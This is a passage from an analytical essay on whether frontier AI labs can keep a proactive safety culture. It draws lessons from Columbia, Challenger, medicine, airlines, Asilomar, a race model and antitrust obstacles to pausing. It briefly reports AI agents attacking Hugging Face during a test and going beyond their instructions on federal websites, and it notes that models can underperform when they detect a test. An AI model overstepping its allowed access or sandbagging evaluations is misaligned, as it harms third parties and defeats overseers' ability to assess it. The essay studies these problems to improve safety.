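The small number of models also makes a good record less informative. Suppose a developer releases three major models a year for ten years without a catastrophe. If every release had carried a 9.5% chance of one, the probability of 30 clean releases in a row would be:

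(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten years without an accident would barely rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of almost one in ten per release. That calculation assumes the risk stays the same, although each new model is more capable than the last. American air traffic controllers handle tens of thousands of flights a day, so they can learn from their record much faster. An AI lab has to judge its safety mostly by how it operates, because it won't have enough releases to judge by results.

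### NASA as a research organization

NASA has long faced a similar problem because it builds a small number of expensive machines, often for conditions that nobody can fully reproduce on the ground, and its mistakes can kill people. Its early history shows that a research organization can become much more reliable while its technology is still new. According to NASA's ASK Magazine (2013), systems engineering, redundancy and environmental testing cut failure rates for robotic spacecraft in the 1950s and 1960s from around 50% to between 5% and 10%. Even a 5% failure rate would be far too high for an airline. Wernher von Braun's rocket team reached very high reliability without systems engineering, so there was more than one way to improve.

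NASA got into trouble when it treated the space shuttle as a proven technology. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003) concluded that human spaceflight "must be viewed as a developmental activity" and that comparing the shuttle with civil or military air transport was a mistake. The summary of the board's report, published by Spaceflight Now, listed the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organizational causes of the accident. According to the board, politicians and NASA had given the shuttle a role that its young technology could not support.

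Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the board's staff, explains in the NASA collection how this mistake affected ordinary decisions. Every mission produced anomalies in many parts of the vehicle, so foam damage didn't stand out. NASA had expected from the start to replace some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and when foam damaged them on the first flight in 1981, staff classified it as a maintenance problem. They stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but did not make time to fully analyze an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Each successful landing strengthened the belief that the vehicle was operational.

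OpenAI's on-call staff treated the June alert much as shuttle engineers treated foam strikes, which they had come to see as routine. Exploratory work produces so many surprises that people need a way to tell which ones matter, and calling the work routine gives them a reason not to check.

Analysts can also trust a tool in conditions it does not suit. Boeing engineers used a computer model called Crater to predict what foam would do to the shuttle. The historian Alexander Brown, whose chapter appears in the same NASA collection, found that the engineers did not know the model's limitations because computers had hidden how the calculation worked. Staff who run an automated test of an AI model's abilities could make the same mistake if they no longer know which models the test was designed for.

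Although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the shuttle developmental, it drew on high-reliability theory to judge NASA and compared it with three organizations that manage high risks successfully. One was the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had decades of experience with a fairly stable technology. In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (*Public Administration Review*, 2008), Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman argued that the board had misread the research, and that NASA's human spaceflight programmes had never been a high-reliability organization and could not become one. They proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

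Boin and Schulman are probably right that the high-reliability label doesn't fit NASA, and their reasoning applies even more strongly to AI developers, who understand their models less well than NASA understood the shuttle. But their argument is a poor excuse for the loss of Columbia. NASA had been seeing foam damage for more than twenty years, and doing exploratory work didn't prevent it from finding out how bad a strike could be. Even an exploratory organization that can't promise very few accidents can be expected to investigate a recurring warning.

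### Three kinds of safety

If exploratory work needs a different standard, medicine may offer one, because a single hospital does both routine and experimental work. *Safer Healthcare* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) distinguishes three approaches to safety.

*Vincent and Amalberti's three approaches, with possible counterparts in AI. The last column is an original addition.*

| Approach | Attitude to risk | Who has most control | Examples | Possible counterpart in AI |
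|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Embrace it | Individual experts | Deep-sea fishing, trauma care | Exploratory research on a new training method |
| High-reliability | Manage it | A prepared team | Firefighting, scheduled surgery | Responding to alerts during a training run |
| Ultra-safe | Avoid it | Regulators and supervisors | Airlines, blood transfusion | Guarding a model's weights |

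Vincent and Amalberti do not think people in adaptive trades are reckless. Fishing skippers would like better systems for avoiding collisions, and the rate of fatal accidents varies by a factor of about four between French ship owners, so some manage the danger better than others. But conditions at sea change too much for extensive rules to work. The high-reliability approach suits hazards that, "while not entirely predictable, are known and understood". The ultra-safe approach often means avoiding the hazard, as European airlines did when a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010.

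The categories are rough. Vincent and Amalberti's chart puts the nuclear industry at the ultra-safe end, even though nuclear plants were among the original cases of high reliability. This doesn't undermine their main point that the task determines which approach fits and that imposing the wrong one is counterproductive. Amalberti makes the same point more firmly in a conference abstract. In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues similarly reject the idea that copying aviation and nuclear power would be enough to make medicine as safe.

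By these criteria, frontier AI research looks adaptive because it depends on a few experts working at the limits of current knowledge. But society tolerates high accident rates among mountaineers partly because they choose to climb, and a fishing crew bears most of the danger itself. A badly contained AI model can harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

Amalberti's abstract suggests changing the task when the approach that fits it isn't safe enough. An AI lab could run a risky experiment on a smaller model, disconnect the experiment from shared systems, or wait until researchers understand the hazard better. In some cases, the lab should not run the experiment at all. A lab that only asked how to do its planned work more carefully would miss these options.

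### What this does to the top of the ladder

Hudson's generative stage combines a way of behaving with a record of very few serious accidents. A lab doing exploratory research can't achieve that record yet, but it can adopt the behaviour. Whether or not anyone understands the model, a junior researcher can stop a run, a manager can thank her for it, and staff can stay uneasy after a year without serious accidents. Exploratory research therefore doesn't prevent a lab from reaching the proactive stage or from meeting the behavioural part of the generative stage.

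It would be dangerous, though, for AI labs to copy the generative trait of relying on few written procedures. Operators with long experience of a hazard can work this way, but nobody has such experience with a model that finished training last week. A lab that dropped its tests and thresholds because its researchers had good judgement would be trusting judgement that nobody has had much chance to check. For now, the sensible aim for a frontier developer is to be proactive and keep its formal systems. This would mostly change what the top stage of the ladder means for AI labs, rather than exclude them from it.

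A lab could misuse the argument by blaming every failure on the novelty of its work. Assessors can guard against this by asking whether the hazard was unknown at the time. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, some of its staff had already seen the agents' message board, so the novelty of the technology is little excuse for that decision.

### The debate about bringing these practices into AI

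Several AI researchers want high-reliability practices in their field. Dietterich focused mainly on organizations that use AI, such as police forces and navies, and argued that nobody should deploy it in high-risk settings where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the idea to researchers themselves. It proposes a code based partly on the preoccupation with failure, with public audits and outside critics, and tries to specify what would count as evidence that a danger is absent. Distinguishing such evidence from a mere failure to find the danger is useful for a lab, since a test may find nothing only because nobody looked properly.

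*Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and rejects the idea that AI is too unusual for established safety methods. Its precedent is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running while engineers constantly change them. Its main tool is an error budget, an amount of failure that managers accept in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month:

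30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

If outages use up the error budget, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Executives can often override this, but the culture strongly discourages it, and staff expect a written review afterwards.

This is encouraging because it shows software companies can accept launch delays as normal. But the method works best for failures that are frequent, measurable and tolerable in small amounts. *Unsafe at any AUC* acknowledges that site reliability engineers aim for the right amount of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid certain losses entirely. An AI lab couldn't sensibly set a budget for catastrophes, but it might set one for unexplained alerts and stop new runs once there were more than its staff could investigate.

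The strongest doubts about high-reliability theory come from safety engineers. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise the theory for confusing reliability with safety. A system can cause an accident even when every component is reliable, meaning that it does its job consistently. An AI model that persistently pursues its assigned goal is reliable in this sense, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that the theory's findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Their criticism applies less to some parts of the theory, such as rewarding people who report mistakes, which helps whether an accident comes from a broken part or from parts that interact badly.

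Labs might also adopt the practices as a ritual. *Unsafe at any AUC* raises this concern even though it recommends many of the practices. It warns that documentation can hide risk in "a mountain of irrelevant and incorrect" paperwork, and that exercises such as injecting faults into a live system become hazards themselves if people think they have solved safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws a related conclusion from Challenger and other disasters, that an organization can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. Researchers who have spent years around tedious security rules would probably be quick to treat new ones as theatre. The danger is real, but it applies to almost any safety practice, including the ones labs already have.

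A narrower proposal is to apply high-reliability practices only to dangerous operations. This fits the original research, because *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the researchers studied parts of larger organizations. On a carrier, for example, they watched flight operations but not navigation, supply or feeding six thousand people. An AI lab could likewise require strict discipline from those who run hacking tests, guard model weights or answer alerts, without requiring it from a researcher working with a small model.

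Dietterich uses police face recognition to show how much the setting matters. At 15 public events in South Wales, it helped police catch 234 wanted people but also produced 2,451 false alarms, or 91.3% of all alarms. Dietterich thinks careful staff could make this work by checking each alarm and looking for patterns, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not do the same. Similarly, an AI lab's model could be acceptable in an isolated test but unacceptable as an agent with access to the company's code.

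Applying high-reliability practices only to dangerous operations is the most practical of the proposals, provided the lab can tell which operations are dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring failed to do this before the Hugging Face attack. *Organizing for Reliability* raises the related concern that people who study only one part of a system may find a precise solution to the wrong problem. A lab that chose this approach would have to apply the practices broadly at first and exempt an activity only after learning how it could go wrong.

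### What a proactive research lab could look like

Flight testing is a good model because it is exploratory by definition. Engineers predict how a new aircraft will behave at each speed and altitude. The pilot begins with the safest conditions, and the engineers compare the instrument readings with their predictions before allowing the next step, a process called expanding the envelope. A surprising reading is a reason to stop even if the aircraft is flying well, because it means the engineers don't understand the aircraft as well as they thought.

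An AI lab could train models in a similar way. Suppose researchers predict that a model will complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and the company's danger threshold is 50%. The model completes 35%. A calculative lab would note that the score is below the threshold and continue training. A proactive lab would pause to find out why the prediction was wrong, because the same error could put the finished model far above the threshold. These pauses would delay training, and most of the delayed runs would turn out to be harmless.

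The comparison with flight testing has limits. An aircraft's speed rises smoothly, but a model can become much more capable in an afternoon if someone gives it a better tool. Some models can also deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which an aircraft can't do. A lab would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the tools a model could use, and look for evidence beyond the test scores.

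The rule in biosafety is that laboratories handling an uncharacterized microbe choose their precautions according to what it might plausibly be, and relax them once they know more. Anthropic borrowed the general idea of safety levels from this field. The equivalent for a hacking evaluation would be to run a new model on machines with no connection to the company's shared systems until staff had seen how it behaves when it gets stuck, but OpenAI's tests lacked that separation.

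Biologists have also applied this rule to a whole line of research. In 1974, leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated danger of each type of experiment. American authorities issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the next several years as evidence of safety accumulated. Biologists could delay their work more easily than an AI company could, and laboratory staff still break biosafety rules when they are tired or in a hurry. But we hope a proactive AI lab would follow the same order, starting with strict precautions and loosening them only after experiments gave researchers a reason to.

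## Whether a company in a capability race can hold a proactive culture

A lab that starts with strict precautions and loosens them later will lose time to any rival that skips them. The novelty of the research is a separate obstacle, which would remain even if a lab had no competitors. Some critics conclude that racing limits how mature a developer's safety culture can become. A company may sincerely want to act on weak signals, but each time it does, it falls further behind, until it either gives up the habit or stops being a frontier developer.

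### Four ways organizations drift

Barkett and colleagues make this argument about organizations, using Diane Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance, from her study of the Challenger disaster. The term describes a gradual slide away from safety norms, which can happen without bad people. The managers and engineers who approved Challenger's launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

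The paper names four mechanisms behind this drift and finds each of them in AI development.

*The four mechanisms and their past examples, from Barkett and colleagues. The last column is an original assessment.*

| Mechanism | Past example | Evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: people who urge caution have to prove the danger | Challenger, 1986: managers overruled engineers who feared that cold would make the booster seals fail | Strong. Companies cited competitors when they weakened their pause commitments |
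| False assurance from past success: people treat a lack of disasters as proof of safety | Challenger: the seals had eroded on earlier flights that landed safely | Mixed. Uneventful releases reassure people, but companies still test each major model |
| Structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act | Three Mile Island, 1979: operators handled anomalies with informal workarounds and didn't report them | Strong at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders of the July response |
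| Erosion of independent oversight: the overseer comes to rely on the company | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19: Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator | Weak as erosion. Outsiders had little access to lose and gained some in 2026 |

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases can't be used to estimate how often drift ends in failure. The three case studies would read the same if 300 organizations had all four mechanisms, which would make the risk of disaster 1%, or if only four did, which would make it 75%.

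The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests the mechanisms are common, but it also weakens the claim that they limit what an organization can achieve, since aviation has them and is very safe.

The cases provide even less evidence about racing. Only Boeing was competing with another company. It modified the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft because Airbus had announced a more efficient rival, and modification was faster and cheaper. NASA was behind its own launch schedule, and the problem at Three Mile Island was mostly that operators couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor.

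A company can counter most of these mechanisms without its rivals' help, though it can do least about production pressure. Barkett and colleagues recommend that managers answer safety objections in writing and that nobody treat an earlier safe release as evidence that the next one will be safe. Neither would delay a model by more than a few days. They also propose giving people outside the management chain that wants to ship a model the power to halt its release. This would cause longer delays, because those people would sometimes use that power.

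### A mathematical model of the race

The works that Barkett and colleagues cite on competition include *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

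A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The value it places on a rival's safe success depends on its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is only 0.2, and the other team can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The second team then compares two outcomes:

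Winning: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Letting the leader win: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

It prefers to win, so the leader's caution has handed the race to a less careful team. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.2 to win:

Winning: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Letting the leader win: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Now the second team gains nothing by racing. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

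0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4

With a lead of 0.05, the leader could sustain a safety level of only 0.1. With the original lead and an enmity of 0.2, it could sustain full safety. Caution is worthwhile when a company is well ahead or when its rivals don't much mind losing. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while the company has a clear lead follows the same logic.

The probabilities themselves mean little, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. It also assumes that the race has a single finish line and that safety only slows a team down. Real developers release several models a year, and carelessness can slow them down too, as it did when OpenAI stopped training after the Hugging Face attack.

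In the model, the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore make a race more dangerous, while letting rivals check each other's safeguards might make it safer.

### Why airlines can compete and still be safe

Airlines are the best-known example of an industry that became safer while its companies competed. The US government stopped setting most fares and routes after 1978, and the accident rate kept falling. From February 2009 to January 2025, the larger US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, cites the industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*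 (2026).

But airlines compete under conditions that AI companies mostly lack.

*Conditions that help competing airlines stay safe. Original comparison.*

| Condition | Airlines | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared regulation | Regulators certify aircraft and crews, and can ground them | Partial. California and the EU have rules, but companies set most of their own thresholds |
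| Liability | Airlines compensate victims and carry insurance | Weak for the worst harms, which could cost more than any company can pay |
| Common incident data | Crews report errors confidentially, and public investigators study accidents | Partial and mostly voluntary |
| Customers who flee danger | Passengers can die in a crash and can choose another airline | Weak. The people a model harms often aren't its users |

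Shared regulation probably matters most because it removes the advantage of skipping safety checks. An airline that skips an inspection risks losing its right to fly, so careful competitors don't have to skip theirs to keep up. Frontier developers face no comparable penalty for skipping a voluntary test, and skipping it lets them release a model sooner.

Researchers' choice of employer can partly substitute for the last condition. Hugging Face was harmed by OpenAI's test without having chosen to take part in it, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave. But researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has an obvious interest in the claim, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says those companies soon become much more interested in that practice.

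Incident data would be the easiest condition to improve. Claims Journal describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. A person familiar with it said it had become part of the annual defence bill.

AI developers also resemble aircraft manufacturers more than airlines, because they design the product. The 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer under competitive pressure can fail even when all four conditions are roughly in place. After the second crash, however, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, which they could do whether or not Boeing was willing to stop. It stayed grounded in the US for about 20 months. American law has no established equivalent of this power for AI models.

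### The offer to pause together

The companies themselves have asked for some of these conditions. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Senior leaders signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

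Anthropic offered to pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same, arguing that a pause by one company would just change who was in front. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company expects to gain by defecting. He points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

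In the most developed proposal he discusses, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, evaluators would test a model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume when the danger is below an agreed threshold. This would remove much of the penalty for finding a problem, because the company that found it would no longer be the only one to stop.

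Competitors who agree not to develop or release products are restricting output, which American courts ordinarily treat as illegal without considering the reasons. Felstead notes that the features needed to make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, are also evidence of an unlawful agreement. Companies could instead each sign a contract with a common auditor, but one company's failed test could still hold back another's product.

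If developers agreed with each other to stop at certain thresholds, a safety justification might not protect them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public. A law requiring developers to stop would largely solve the problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but Felstead saw no sign that one was coming.

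On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement, because each company is free to slow down by itself. But OpenAI representatives have told reporters that they talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The plaintiffs will presumably seek details of those talks.

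The companies disagreed about this risk even before the suit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Three days later, Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Both could be right, because sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing to stop training.

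The US government's position is another obstacle. A Treasury official argued that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Even with a lawful agreement among themselves, American companies would still worry about Chinese ones.

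### A standards body without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could reduce production pressure a little, because if all three had to run the same two-week test, none would fall behind the others by running it.

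After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities founded a comparable body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Many people credit it with raising standards. But a government regulator backed it, and its members knew that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. They also rarely competed for the same customers.

The AI companies' body would have no regulator behind it, and its members would write the standards they had to meet. Barkett and colleagues see the same danger in the companies' frameworks, which they compare to Boeing certifying its own aircraft. The body also couldn't bind a careless developer that declined to join. I expect it would help more with shared test methods and incident reports than with any decision to stop.

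### Slowing down alone

Both leading companies have nevertheless slowed down without an agreement. In late September 2026, OpenAI halted training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards and expected to pause again in future. The halt was reactive, but it followed incidents much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, since they seem to have exposed no private data.

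Anthropic's delay is better evidence about racing. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

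Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is thin evidence, and the price may have moved for other reasons, but investors didn't punish the company much. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in September gives a less flattering explanation for the companies' caution in general, describing Anthropic and OpenAI as positioning themselves as careful market leaders just when they needed fresh capital before going public. If so, caution has some commercial value, which makes it easier for a racing company to sustain, but companies may prefer the kinds of caution that investors can see.

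Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race while asking for it to slow down. In the race model, a company gives up the least by being cautious when it is ahead. A six-week delay would be stronger evidence of a proactive culture if it came from a company in third place.

The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much competition limits voluntary caution. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, between a seventh and a quarter as long. A shorter trial may be a sensible way to start, but it also suggests that the company doesn't want to accept the full delay alone.

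### The case for staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) justifies racing by arguing that a careful company has more influence if it is at the frontier. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy a leader's published safety methods, and they have to match its practices if they want the same recruits and customers. He admits a "real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

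There is some evidence for this influence. Other developers wrote frameworks modelled on Anthropic's, and lawmakers later drew on them. But GovAI's researchers worry that rivals may also copy Anthropic's retreat from pausing. The argument is also hard to disprove, because Anthropic could say that the strategy is working if rivals become more careful, and that the world needs a responsible leader even more if they become less careful. Anthropic could make the argument easier to test by saying in advance what would persuade it that its presence was doing more harm than good. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which is a much more extreme condition.

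On 18 November 2026, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety rejected Anthropic's claim to be the careful developer, calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Their criticism is strongest on self-improvement, where being first directly increases the danger. It doesn't settle whether the industry would be more careful without Anthropic, the question on which Amodei's argument depends.

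Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq the next day and closed the day valued at about $1.76 trillion, though this soon fell closer to $1 trillion. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

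In these accounts, growth is at least as much to blame as the listing, which was nine days old when the article appeared. People who join a famous company of 5,000 have more varied motives than those who joined a small group of worried researchers, and that would be true even if Anthropic had stayed private. The listing adds shareholders who can sell whenever a delay disappoints them, and employees who can watch the value of their shares change every day. Shortly before the listing, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate. That seems about right, and the listing is more likely to weaken the culture than strengthen it.

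### Impossible, unstable or costly

The claim that racing companies can't have a good safety culture can mean any of three things. The strongest version is that racing makes the upper stages impossible. Individual decisions at Anthropic are evidence against this for the proactive stage. While competing hard, the company protected Claude Opus 4 before it had to, froze changes to its training tasks for a month in 2026, and then delayed its next model. A few good decisions don't amount to a culture, but we wouldn't expect to see them at all if racing ruled out proactive behaviour. There is no example either way for the generative stage.

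A more modest claim is that proactive behaviour sets a company back in a race. This is almost certainly true, but the setbacks have so far been bearable. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and Anthropic at least six more, and both are still among the leaders. Nobody has yet tested a delay of a year, or one that would let a rival take a large share of the market.

The third claim, that racing makes a proactive culture unstable, fits the evidence best. A lead, money and public attention make it easier for a company to be cautious, but it can lose all three within months. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because of competition, although as far as anyone can tell, none of its people had stopped caring about safety. Airlines depend less on their managers' resolve because regulators enforce minimum safety standards even in bad years.

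Instability is also the easiest of the three claims to test. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic's safeguards still aren't ready, the January decision will be much more informative than the one Anthropic made while it was ahead.
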